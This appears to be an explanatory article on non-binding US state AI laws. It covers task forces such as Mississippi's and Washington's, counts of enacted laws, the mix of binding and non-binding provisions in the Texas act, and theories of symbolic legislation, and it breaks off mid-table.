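# What non-binding AI laws do: task forces, studies and symbolic statutes

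## What counts as a non-binding AI law

A non-binding AI law is a statute or resolution about artificial intelligence that puts no enforceable duty on private parties. Many such laws set up a task force, a temporary body that studies AI and advises lawmakers. Others order a report, declare principles, pay for research or training, or regulate only the government's own use of AI. Most American examples come from the states, which have passed far more AI laws than Congress. People disagree about whether these laws build up a government's ability to deal with AI, bring binding rules closer, delay them, or only show voters that legislators are concerned.

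Mississippi enacted a simple non-binding AI law in 2025. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2426* (2025) created the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force, and the governor signed the bill on March 18, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2426*. A state senator and a state representative chair the task force. The other five voting seats go to the attorney general and the heads of the state's information technology department, AI education and research network, homeland security office and National Guard. Nonvoting advisers from business, schools, health care, farming and entertainment may join them.

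The bill gave the task force fifteen days to hold its first meeting. Its members must review what Congress and other states have done about privacy, liability, bias and copyright, recommend uses of AI in state agencies, and propose ways to fund the technology. They must also prepare "tentative drafts of any necessary proposed revisions to the Mississippi Code." The task force reports to the legislature by December 1 each year and dissolves at the end of 2027.

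All of these duties fall on public bodies. The task force must meet and report, and a legislative oversight committee must supply clerical help. No company has to register, disclose or test anything, and the bill sets no penalties, even for the task force. The first annual report, the Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force's *Report One* (2026), is dated January 13, 2026, six weeks after the deadline.

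The bill changes the law in smaller ways. The task force may accept money from corporations and foundations, and its meetings and records are exempt from the state's open-meetings and public-records laws. The stated reason for the exemption is that the work touches on security. One clause, apparently carried over from another bill, lets members seek help from organizations "with expertise in domestic relations."

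### Who bears the duty

"Non-binding" is a slightly misleading term for these laws. Senate Bill 2426 is a statute with the same force as any other, and a task force that never reported would be breaking it. But the bill contains no private-sector mandate, meaning a legal duty on companies or individuals outside government that a regulator or court can enforce. A law is non-binding if it doesn't require anyone outside government to do or stop doing something, or if nobody can enforce that requirement.

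The test does not show how much effect a law has. A study can lead to a strict rule, and a binding prohibition can be so narrow that no company has to change anything. Non-binding laws therefore overlap with, but are not the same as, symbolic legislation, which benefits its makers politically while doing little towards its stated aim.

Five kinds of law meet the definition. The least demanding is the resolution, a formal statement adopted by a legislature that usually does not have the force of law. A chamber might use one to urge Congress to act or to express a view about some use of AI, without requiring anyone, including the government, to do anything. Legislatures sometimes use resolutions to set up their own study committees, and those resolutions belong with the study mandates.

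A study mandate orders a public body to study AI and report on it. Mississippi's bill is one example. The body may be called a task force, commission, council or working group. In 2024, for example, Delaware created a commission and Idaho a council to recommend statewide processes and guidelines for AI in government (Hooshidary, Canada and Clark, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, National Conference of State Legislatures).

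Framework laws state principles and assign roles within government, leaving the detailed rules for later. East Asian countries often call them basic laws, and Japan passed a law of this type in 2025. A framework law is non-binding unless it also imposes enforceable duties on companies.

Laws that bind only agencies are the hardest to call non-binding, because they can be quite demanding. Connecticut passed one in 2023 that requires an annual inventory of every state system that uses AI, and an assessment before deployment to check that the system will not cause unlawful discrimination. By November 2024, Hooshidary and colleagues found, at least ten states had told their agencies to list the AI systems they use. A 2025 California law requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. These laws can also affect companies indirectly. An agency that has to assess a system before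 using it will want information from the vendor, though the vendor's obligation comes from a contract it chose to sign. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, includes bills of this type in its tally of legislation that affects industry.

The last group promotes AI by spending money or removing obstacles. It includes budget items for AI investment and education, permission to test autonomous vehicles, "right to compute" laws that protect access to computing from government restriction, and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules.

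Some AI laws are hard to classify as binding or non-binding. Mississippi's House Bill 1723, passed in 2026, wrote a definition of "artificial intelligence" into state law, according to Ungovr's *Mississippi*, a page on a small tracking site. A definition requires nothing on its own, but if a later mandate uses it, its breadth will determine which companies the mandate covers.

### Unenforced laws, voluntary standards and executive orders

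A law that nobody enforces is still binding. The duty exists, and a new attorney general or a court could give it effect without any further vote by the legislature. The same goes for a law whose start date lies in the future. Colorado passed broad duties for companies that build or use "high-risk" AI in 2024, then postponed them until June 2026. A Colorado company had nothing to do under the act in 2025, but only because of a date. (In 2026 legislators scaled the act back considerably.)

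Voluntary standards come from outside the legislature. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A legislature can give such a standard legal weight by referring to it in a statute, as Texas has done.

Governors and presidents issue executive orders, which mainly direct agencies. By late 2024, governors in more than ten states had issued orders to study government use of AI. Mississippi's governor issued Executive Order 1584, telling agencies to list their AI systems and write policies for them. A separate statute set up the state's study group and gave agencies less to do than the order did.

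The name "task force" does not reliably show that a measure is non-binding. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created the AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that the administration finds too burdensome. The task force does not conduct studies or write reports for legislators.

### How many there are

The *2025 State of State AI Policy* from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, comes close to sorting laws by who has duties under them. Legislators in every state introduced a total of 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025, and 144 became law, up from 99 in 2024.

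| What the law does | Laws, 2025 | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandates | 27 | 19% | Mississippi's task force |
| Mandates on the public sector only | 22 | 15% | California's disclosure rule for police reports |
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 46% | Texas's rule that sites remove sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request |
| Specific mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 | 20% | California's safety reporting rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models |

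The first two rows hold the non-binding laws, which make up 49 of the 144, or about a third. An earlier count from the same firm, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), covered 136 laws and found that 110 of them, or 81%, placed no mandate on private developers (organizations that build AI systems) or deployers (those that use them in their business). That 81% is the relevant figure for a software company's lawyers. But 65 of the 110 laws dealt with deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, and a private person who breaks such a law can face prosecution or a lawsuit. Excluding the deepfake laws leaves 45 of 136, again about a third. Quoting 81% as the share of AI laws that bind nobody outside government therefore more than doubles the true figure.

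The best count for 2026 covers only the first half of the year. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1. New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Scott Babwah Brennen directs, had counted 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. The number of states enacting AI laws had fallen more sharply, from 39 to 29, and Brennen thinks federal pressure may be part of the reason.

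The total has risen since. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September California's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, and others were awaiting his decision. In a December review, the trade association CCIA (2026) also listed California laws on digital replicas and an Illinois law that requires outside audits of large frontier developers.

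Brennen grouped the 2026 laws by topic, so his count does not show what share are non-binding. That share may have shrunk, since the topics he singled out are ones where the duty normally falls on a company. Fourteen of the new laws regulate companion chatbots, at least six restrict how health insurers use AI, and others limit pricing by algorithm.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of state AI laws for 2025 range from 73 to 159. Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 laws in 27 states by late October. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, counted roughly 100 in 38 states. MultiState lists 144 in its annual review and 145 on its tracking page, and NYU lists 159.

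Much of the variation in counts comes from how people define an AI law. MultiState's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, includes task forces, sandboxes, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition as "AI-related". Gluck and colleagues excluded bills that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, fund workforce training or set up task forces, and counted 210 bills where others had more than a thousand. In Colorado alone, CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills since 2021, of which only 38 have AI as their main subject.

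Dates and counting methods explain some of the remaining differences between tallies. A tally that closes in October misses laws signed in November and December. New York often moves one law as two companion bills, which MultiState counts once among enacted laws but separately among introduced bills. Two Virginia laws in MultiState's 2025 list were signed in 2024 because the state's session straddled both years.

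None of this fully explains why NYU found fifteen more laws than MultiState. NYU's *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, also defines the field broadly, including everything from rules for state agencies to safety protocols for frontier models. Data center laws don't explain the difference either, since NYU counts those separately (there were 37). Only a law-by-law comparison would explain it, and the lists may differ by more than fifteen laws, since each may include some that the other omits.

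These choices affect non-binding laws most, and a tracker built for corporate compliance teams drops them first. *US State AI Legislation*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers only bills that cut across sectors and leaves out those on state government's own use of AI. Yet public-sector governance is the most common theme in the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), with 223 bills introduced, about twice as many as consumer protection.

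### One statute, clause by clause

All of these tallies treat a statute as a single unit, as do international ones such as Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which covers the G20 countries and counts a law once however many AI provisions it contains. This works for Mississippi's bill but works badly for the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, House Bill 149, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

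Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House* describes an earlier version of the act that would have put accountability duties on private developers. Legislators removed most of the private mandates before passage. Experts have classified the enacted law in conflicting ways, each of which fits part of the text. MultiState put it under broad mandates on developers, with California's frontier AI law, while Gluck and colleagues called it a government-use law.

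| Provision | Who must comply | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system | Government agencies | Binds agencies only |
| Tell patients that AI plays a part in their care | Health care providers | Private-sector mandate |
| No AI that intentionally encourages self-harm, violence or crime | Any developer or deployer | Private-sector mandate |
| No AI built with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights, or with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Any developer or deployer | Private-sector mandate |
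| No AI built or distributed with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Any developer or distributor | Private-sector mandate |
| No social scoring, and limits on identifying people by biometric data | Governmental entities | Binds agencies only |
| Include AI systems in agencies' technology inventories | State agencies | Binds agencies only |
| Texas Artificial Intelligence Council | The council | Study and advice |
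| Sandbox for testing AI for up to 36 months without a license | The state's information technology department, and companies that apply | Promotion |
| No local rules on the use of AI systems | Cities and counties | None of the five |

The mandates on private companies are binding. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. After that, a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. The attorney general can also require a company to describe an AI system's purpose, training data and safeguards, but only after a consumer complains.

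The act's prohibitions are also narrow. Most depend on what the developer intended, and under the discrimination clause, unequal results alone do not prove intent. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could probably comply without changing its product. A defendant also escapes liability if it substantially complies with the federal risk framework, or another recognized one, and finds the violation through its own internal review.

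Some summaries of the Texas act don't match its text. MultiState describes the final act as keeping broad transparency duties for private deployers, but the enacted text places the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI on governmental agencies and, in a separate subsection, on health care providers. Another subsection begins "a person is required to make the disclosure," which sounds broader but refers back to the agencies' duty. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*, an entry in the AGORA database of policy documents, gives the new council's purpose as "to regulate AI," but the act forbids the council from adopting rules or issuing guidance that binds anyone.

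The ban on local rules fits none of the five kinds. It puts no duty on any company, so by itself it is non-binding, but it takes away the power of Texas cities and counties to impose their own duties. A statute can therefore reduce private-sector mandates, and a count of new mandates would miss that.

Other states' laws raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. MultiState uses Utah's Senate Bill 332 both as its simplest example of a law without private mandates and as an example of a broad mandate on deployers. The first label fits because the act it extends confirms that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and the second because the same act requires some professionals to disclose their use of AI. MultiState also lists New Mexico's House Bill 178 among the private mandates, but the bill directs the state board of nursing to write standards, and only the board has a duty until it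 acts.

A clause that binds state agencies may not bind them every year. Section 9 of the Texas act excuses an agency from any duty to take action under the act in a fiscal year for which the legislature has appropriated no money for that duty. The agency must then report the omission in its next budget request and estimate what compliance would cost. As worded, the exception covers only duties to act, so the AI inventories depend on funding but the ban on social scoring does not.

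## Symbolic legislation and how to recognise it

Critics often call a law symbolic when it orders something without guaranteeing the money to do it, as parts of the Texas act do. Since the 1950s, political scientists and sociologists have tried to explain why legislatures pass laws that change little. They disagree about who benefits and whether anyone intends the laws to fail. Most of their examples are binding laws with penalties, so the theory needs some adjustment to apply to task forces and resolutions.

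### Who gains from a law that does little

Many later writers start from the account given by Murray Edelman, an American political scientist. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) he asked why the public so often goes quiet after the government promises to regulate business. By "quiescence" he meant an absence of protest, which an observer can see, whereas apathy is a state of mind. He argued that some people may want resources from a policy, meaning goods or freedom to act, while others may want a symbol that somebody has a threat under control.

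Edelman's book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) distinguishes small, organized groups, which have precise information and pursue specific benefits, from large, unorganized groups, which have vaguer information and respond to symbols. A sternly worded statute satisfies the large group, which stops watching while the small group bargains with the regulator. Edelman had antitrust policy, utility regulation and banking controls in mind. He argued that such laws, as "reassurances that threats in the economic environment are under control," let organized groups take more than they could have taken with no law at all. Arnold Kling's blog post *a must read* (2010), which quotes these passages at length, also highlights Edelman's remark that the Federal Communications Commission stressed public service most emphatically when it was letting broadcasters concentrate their control of an area.

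In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), a study of the American temperance movement's campaign against alcohol, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield described a different benefit, public standing. He argued that Prohibition mattered to many native-born, small-town Protestants because it showed whose way of life the nation officially respected. On this view, a law can benefit its supporters even if few people obey it.

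A 1948 Norwegian statute limited housemaids' working hours and set other terms for their employment. When Vilhelm Aubert and his colleagues interviewed maids and housewives in Oslo a few years later, they found that many households broke the rules and that many of the women knew little about them. In practice, enforcement depended on a maid complaining about the family she worked for. Aubert later attributed the mismatch between the generous rules and their weak enforcement to a bargain in parliament. The rules satisfied members who wanted reform and the weak enforcement satisfied those who did not, so the bargain did not depend on deceiving the public.

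David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) explains why an individual legislator would go along with such a law. Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want reelection above all and pursue it partly through position-taking, which means making a public statement or casting a vote for the credit it earns, whatever its effect on policy. Voters can find out how a member voted but can rarely trace a change in their lives to that member, so a bill's supporters have little reason to check whether it works once it has passed. Mayhew used the word "symbolic" only for cases in which Congress prescribes a result and then does not do what it would take to achieve it.

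Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, describes people who use laws as "position-markers." Someone who supports harsher sentences to look tough will not change their mind when evidence shows that harsher sentences fail. By the same reasoning, legislators who pass an AI law mainly to take a position will not ask later what it did, and outsiders can look for that lack of follow-up.

### Strict laws that nobody can carry out

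In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), the law professor John Dwyer argued that even a very strict law can be symbolic. His example was section 112 of the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants so as to leave an ample margin of safety for public health. For a substance that may cause cancer at any dose, the only limit that clearly meets this standard is zero, which would have shut down whole industries.

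The agency mostly avoided the choice by regulating very little. It set standards for only seven substances in two decades (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). In 1990 Congress rewrote the section, listing more than 100 pollutants and telling the agency to base its standards on what control technology could achieve.

Dwyer argued that legislators took credit for protecting health and left the agency and the courts to face the costs. In a law review article on the act, Giovinazzo summarizes the charge as Congress setting a lofty goal without explaining how anyone could reach it. Yet section 112 imposed binding duties and carried penalties. A statute requiring AI developers to guarantee that their systems never cause harm would probably have the same defect, because no developer could comply and a regulator would be reluctant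 to close them all.

### Effect and political use

In *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception* (2007), the German environmental researcher Jens Newig combined these ideas into a comparison that others can repeat. He distinguished how much a law does for its stated aim from how useful it is to the politicians who pass it.

His main example of a symbolic law is Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995, a response to high ozone levels on hot days. In a 1993 poll, 72% supported banning traffic in cities once ozone passed certain limits, and 22% opposed it. In another poll, 86% supported speed limits during smog. The car industry fought even temporary speed limits because it feared they would set a precedent for a general limit on the motorways. The act allowed driving bans on the worst days but exempted so many drivers that it had little effect on ozone.

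Press coverage of summer smog dropped abruptly after the act passed. Newig thinks the act caused the drop, since attention to environmental problems normally fades more slowly. He measured attention mainly through one left-wing newspaper, though he reports the same pattern in the other national papers. He contrasts the act with a 1983 ordinance on large power and heating plants, which responded to fears about dying forests and did reduce pollution.

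Newig blames citizens as well as politicians. People may want the government to solve a problem but not want to bear the burden of solving it, and a weak law satisfies both wishes for a while. He calls this societal self-deception. He also studied a 1994 waste law that achieved almost as little as the smog act, but judged it less symbolic because its makers had believed in it.

### Five signs to check

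These theories suggest five signs that an outsider can look for in a law: a budget, a deadline, a named recipient, a sanction and follow-up.

A budget matters because a duty without staff or money often goes undone. *More than Symbols* (Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that scholars often use "symbolic" for policies that lack funding or the means to carry them out. A deadline makes it clear when a duty has not been met. A named recipient is a person or body that must act on the law or receive its results, such as a committee that can write legislation. A sanction counts only if someone can impose it, and the Norwegian housemaids mostly could not.

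Follow-up is whatever happens after the vote, such as a committee holding a hearing on the report, or the legislature funding the program or fixing the law. Follow-up takes a year or more to observe, while the other four signs are in the text from the first day.

| Sign | Clean Air Act, section 112 (1970) | Mississippi's AI task force (2025) | California's AI resolution (2018) | US House resolution on ethical AI (2019) |
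|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The EPA's general funds | Clerical help, and donations if offered | None | None |
| Deadline | For listing pollutants and for proposing standards | Report every December 1 | None | None |
| Named recipient | The EPA's administrator | The state legislature | None with a duty to act | None |
| Sanction | Penalties for polluters | None | None | None |
| Follow-up | Seven standards in two decades | First report six weeks late | None required | No vote |

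Section 112 has the first four signs but was still symbolic by Dwyer's account, so follow-up deserves the most weight. The other signs are still useful, because a law that lacks them all will probably do little.

The signs also cover only half of Newig's comparison. Fernández Blanco (2025), in *Symbolic Legislation, Efficacy, Effectiveness and Legislative Error*, points out that plenty of ineffective laws, such as the rules against jaywalking in some cities, have no symbolic value. In her view, a law becomes mainly symbolic when two conditions are both met: people widely ignore it or it misses its goal, and part of the community values it more for what it stands for than for what it orders. She treats this as a matter of degree. To show that an AI law is symbolic, a critic needs evidence that somebody valued or used it as a symbol, such as campaign material or speeches that credit it with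 protecting the public.

The regulated industry's reaction is another clue. Kling applied Edelman's theory to the new American consumer finance agency and to Elizabeth Warren, the politician most associated with it. One commenter asked why financial firms were fighting Warren if the agency was an empty symbol, and another replied that the fight might itself be theater. Strong industry opposition suggests that a law has substance, but a lack of opposition doesn't show that it is symbolic. Companies may stay silent because a law is harmless to them or because they helped write it.

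### AI resolutions

Resolutions show the fewest of the five signs. In 2018 the California legislature unanimously adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. The principles are 23 short statements from a 2017 conference organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They cover research funding, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Under the last principle, developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

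The resolution's only instruction was for the legislature's clerk to send copies to the sponsor, Assembly member Kevin Kiley, for distribution. California passed binding safety rules for frontier AI seven years later, in 2025, but the resolution had set up no process that could lead to them.

Representative Brenda Lawrence of Michigan introduced House Resolution 153 in February 2019. It would have put the US House on record as supporting guidelines for the ethical development of AI, with aims such as transparency, privacy and accountability. It named no agency to write the guidelines. The House never voted on it, so it shows only the position of its sponsors.

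Both texts are position-taking in Mayhew's sense, but neither is symbolic legislation in Newig's, because he excludes declarations that create no legal duties and do not claim to have practical effects. Nobody who read California's resolution could have thought it restricted an AI company, so it would be unfair to call it deceptive, but it was not a safety measure.

Congress passes many openly ceremonial laws, which name post offices, award medals and authorize commemorative coins. By the Pew Research Center's count, they made up between 11% and 39% of the laws enacted in each Congress from 1989 to early 2019. In 1985 and 1986, commemorative laws reached about 41%. Political scientists have found that Congress tends to pass more of them when it passes fewer substantive laws, particularly during gridlock.

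About a third of state AI laws in 2025 were non-binding. That falls within Pew's range, but the comparison is loose because most non-binding AI laws give a public body work to do, unlike laws that name post offices. The federal figures are more useful as a reminder that legislatures always pass some laws mainly to express something.

### Are non-binding AI laws merely symbolic?

People who dismiss non-binding AI laws rarely spell out their reasoning. It seems to rest on four claims:

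1. Non-binding AI laws do little to achieve their stated aims.
2. Legislators gain politically from passing them.
3. Legislators know that the laws will do little and pass them for the political gain.
4. The laws calm the public and so reduce the pressure for binding rules.

A law is symbolic if it has little effect but brings political gain. The claim about what legislators know adds an accusation of deception, and the claim about the public adds one of harm. A critic can be right about only some of these claims.

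Whether a law has failed depends on which aim critics judge it by. A law that commissions a study achieves its stated aim when the report is delivered. The theory of symbolic legislation gives critics little help with such laws, because Newig sets declaratory laws aside and Fernández Blanco limits her analysis to laws that impose prohibitions or obligations. Laws without penalties can also influence conduct through courts, purchasing rules and public expectations.

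Critics can reply that lawmakers often promise more than a study. Mississippi's task force, for example, has "Regulation" in its title but can only draft bills for others to pass. The criticism is fair where a law's title or its sponsors' speeches raised expectations of more than a study. It is then reasonable to judge the law by whether the draft bills appear and whether anyone introduces them.

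The best evidence on how legislators treat AI bills comes from *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024). It covers the 181 AI bills on the National Conference of State Legislatures' list from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which were enacted, and 32 roll calls on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes. Two coders sorted the bills by topic. They counted a bill as consumer protection if its language was about guarding the public against misuse of AI or about equal treatment. Most of the rest dealt with economic development.

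On consumer-protection bills, the model's predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after accounting for party. On the other bills, the researchers found no clear gap by party or ideology. Votes on AI bills overall grew more partisan over the period, and by the final year they divided the parties more than the average roll call did.

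The coding does not support reading this as a gap between binding and non-binding laws, with both parties willing to vote for bills that impose no obligations. The categories record what a bill was about, but not who had to comply. A 2022 Colorado bill on facial recognition, for example, counted as consumer protection although it set rules for government agencies. The lack of a gap on other bills may also reflect how few votes there were to analyze, and Republicans still voted for most of the consumer-protection bills that reached a final vote.

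The votes cast some doubt on the political gain, because a legislator doesn't stand out by voting yes when nearly everyone does. The bills that split the parties, which were on consumer protection, may be better for position-taking. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) builds its case studies around regulatory laws because the political stakes are lower for measures that only create a task force. Lower stakes reduce both the risk and the reward of voting for a task force.

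Another result from Parinandi and colleagues gives the critics some support. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, and the researchers suspect that legislators worried about how it would look to promote AI while voters feared for their jobs. If so, appearances affect whether states adopt these laws. But the researchers infer this motive from a correlation. The inflation measure was a single national figure for each year, so other national changes in 2021 and 2022 could explain part of the pattern.

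The claim that legislators know their laws will do little is the hardest to prove, since no legislator will say so. The book chapter *Symbolic Legislation Under Judicial Control* defines symbolic laws as deceptive, with stated purposes that cannot be achieved and that hide other purposes. Fernández Blanco rejects this definition. She argues that badly drafted laws may only show a lack of skill, and that some laws become symbolic because they fail. Her example is the prohibition of abortion, which she thinks legislators usually passed in a sincere attempt to protect the fetus. She calls it ineffective because, in the figures she cites, 39% of unintended pregnancies end in abortion where it is completely banned and 41% where it is legal.

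Legislators also have a legitimate reason to study AI before regulating it. Few of them are experts, the technology changes within a single session, and a premature definition can be hard to undo. This does not excuse a legislature that ignores one study and then orders another. Ordering the second study is better evidence of motive than anything in the text of one law, because by then the legislature is partly responsible for its own lack of knowledge.

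**Public calm.** Edelman's theory predicts that a reassuring law will quiet demands for a stronger one, and Newig's smog coverage fits that prediction. Recent experiments in France suggest that symbolic measures can instead raise support for stronger ones. Tallent and colleagues define a symbolic policy as one that sends a meaningful message but has little material impact, such as a citizens' assembly with no binding power. They asked people about unpopular climate measures, including a lower highway speed limit and a ban on short flights. Support rose when the package also required ministers to travel by train or banned private jets. In a later experiment, a yearly debate in parliament on a measure proposed by citizens raised support for a carbon tax.

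The researchers concluded from 53 interviews that these gestures made the costly policies seem fairer and the government more credible. AI task forces differ from the French gestures in two important ways. The gestures accompanied a costly policy, while a task force often comes years before one or instead of one. Ministers who take the train also visibly accept a burden, whereas legislators give up nothing by creating a task force. The experiments therefore show that symbols don't always reduce support for stronger measures, but they don't show that AI task forces increase it.

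In the states, early AI laws do not seem to have quieted legislators. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states, about 2% of those they contacted, and studied enacted laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They concluded that early agreement on soft measures had given way to disputes over stronger tools. Legislators also later introduced far more AI bills. But Edelman was writing about the public, and legislators can keep working on a subject after most voters have stopped following it.

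## What AI task forces are and what they have produced

Most study mandates create a task force or similar body. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counted 31 states with an "AI committee," its term for any council, working group or task force on AI in the legislative or executive branch. Eighteen of those states had published at least one committee report.

Governors created some of the committees by executive order. California's report came from a 2023 order on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and Wisconsin's came from the Governor's Task Force on Workforce and Artificial Intelligence. These bodies are not based on a statute, so they fall outside the strict definition of non-binding AI laws, but they work in much the same way.

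### How a task force works

An enabling clause in a bill, resolution or order creates a task force and defines what it must study. The assignment can be very narrow. Oregon's task force had to examine AI terms and definitions, starting with those that federal agencies use, according to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office (2024). Guam's has the broader job of designing a regulatory framework for both the government and private companies.

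The Kansas Health Institute (2026), a nonprofit research organization, compared 16 measures on AI task forces in twelve states and Guam. Four had become law by February 2026. The institute lists a fifth, in Virginia, as failed because legislators merged it into another bill, which the governor signed. The table below shows the four enacted measures and one that was still pending.

| Measure | Who sits | Who receives the reports | Deadlines |
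|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, House Concurrent Resolution 3 (pending) | Seven legislators | The legislature | One report by January 31, 2026 |
| Guam, Bill 64 | Eleven voting members from the legislature, agencies, business and elsewhere | The speaker of the legislature | Three progress reports, a draft framework, and a final report 18 to 20 months after the first meeting |
| Maryland, House Bill 956 | Legislators, officials, and people from industry, universities, civil rights and consumer groups | Two named committees of the legislature | Every July 1, from 2026 |
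| Mississippi, Senate Bill 2426 | Two legislators and five officials, with nonvoting advisers | The legislature | Every December 1 until 2027 |
| West Virginia, House Bill 3187 | Officials and industry representatives, with two nonvoting legislators | The legislature and the governor | Every July 1 until 2027 |

The measures differ in who may vote. Alaska's task force would consist entirely of legislators. Mississippi does not let outsiders vote, while the two legislators on West Virginia's task force have no vote. Legislators on a task force can introduce its proposals themselves, which outside experts cannot do, but a task force without outsiders has to bring in any expertise it lacks.

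Governors and legislative leaders usually each appoint some of a task force's members. Two New Jersey bills would also require party balance among the legislators on an advisory council. They would place the council "in, but not of" the state's information technology office, so the office would house the council but have no control over its findings.

None of the 16 measures gives the body power to make rules or enforce them. One failed Texas bill would have given its council information beyond testimony by requiring state agencies to send it an inventory of their automated decision systems by July 1, 2026, five months before the council's report was due.

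Task force members often serve unpaid. Maryland does not pay its workgroup members, and the failed Texas bill would not even have covered expenses. This leaves much of the work to staff. In Oregon, legislative analysts compiled the draft recommendations from members' earlier discussions. A failed Missouri bill would have given its task force research, legal and bill-drafting services, whereas Mississippi's task force gets clerical help. Washington's law allows payment for members who have low incomes or relevant lived experience, according to a bill analysis by the Washington State Legislature.

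Early meetings deal mainly with procedure. The agenda for the first meeting of Washington's task force included training on the open-meetings and public-records laws, according to the page for *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024), a broadcast by TVW, the state's public affairs network. Oregon Legislature minutes show that Oregon's members adopted rules and chose a chair. The chair, Skip Newberry, ran the state's technology trade association and had nominated himself.

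After that, members hear from experts, companies and advocacy groups. State task forces generally work under open-meetings laws, although Mississippi's is exempt. Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025) describes the work as slow and at times boring to the public, and says the press mostly doesn't cover it.

**Votes and reports.** Members then vote on recommendations and may well vote for less regulation. In December 2024, a Wisconsin legislative study committee voted by mail on whether lawmakers should concentrate on data privacy instead of regulating AI. The proposal passed 7 to 4, according to a memo by the committee's staff attorneys, Larson, Koss and Ward (2024). The two Republican legislators who voted were in favor, the two Democrats were against, and the nonlegislators voted 5 to 2 in favor.

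The timing of a report affects how useful it is to the legislature. A failed Kentucky resolution set a report deadline of November 21, 2025, so that committees could consider any recommendations before the 2026 session. Alaska's proposed task force would have expired on February 2, 2026, but the resolution to create it was still pending on February 13, when the Kansas Health Institute published its table. Legislators would have to change the dates before the task force could do anything.

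Most task forces expire soon after their last report. Guam's dissolves two years after its first meeting unless the legislature extends it. Once a task force dissolves, it can no longer answer questions about its proposals or press anyone to adopt them, so follow-up depends on people who stay in government.

### Washington State, 2024 to 2026

Washington's task force did most of what its enabling law required. Bob Ferguson, then the attorney general and now the governor, requested the law, as the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2024) explained in its first report. The legislature passed it in 2024 as Senate Bill 5838, which required three reports. The attorney general's office provided the staff.

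The task force had 19 members. The legislature's four party caucuses each had a seat, as did four state offices. The rest went to the police, academia, organized labor, several industries and community groups, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. A seat's label doesn't always indicate where its holder works. For example, the member listed for the LGBTQ+ community was a senior director at the software company Salesforce.

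The first meeting, on July 26, 2024, lasted three hours and covered bylaws and subcommittees. During public comment, Changlin Li of an AI safety group in Seattle objected to the two-year schedule. "AI is not kind to organizations that move on a scale of years," he told the members, according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney General's AI Task Force holds its first meeting*.

Organizational work did take up part of the schedule. According to Summit Law Group's *Inaugural Report Update*, the members approved their bylaws only on October 29, when they also merged six of their subcommittees into three, citing "operational challenges." On December 16, almost five months after they first met, they held their first vote on a recommendation, which was for the legislature to make it easier to prosecute people over AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

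Subcommittees did most of the work of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force, meeting more than 75 times in two years while the full task force met nine times. The task force's *Interim Report* (2025) describes how an idea became a recommendation. A subcommittee chose a topic, consulted experts and interested groups, and approved a draft. Staff sent the draft to more than 300 people and posted it online for comment. The full task force then debated it in public and voted by roll call.

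The members adopted eight recommendations this way in August and September 2025, and two more on April 24, 2026. In *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (2026), Christine Brewer, who lobbies for an association of insurance agents, listed the outcomes of all eleven as of August 2026. The outcomes in the table come from her list, except for the timing of the chatbot law.

| Recommendation | Vote (yes–no–abstain) | Outcome by August 2026 |
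|---|---|---|
| Amend the law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Approved December 2024 | Enacted |
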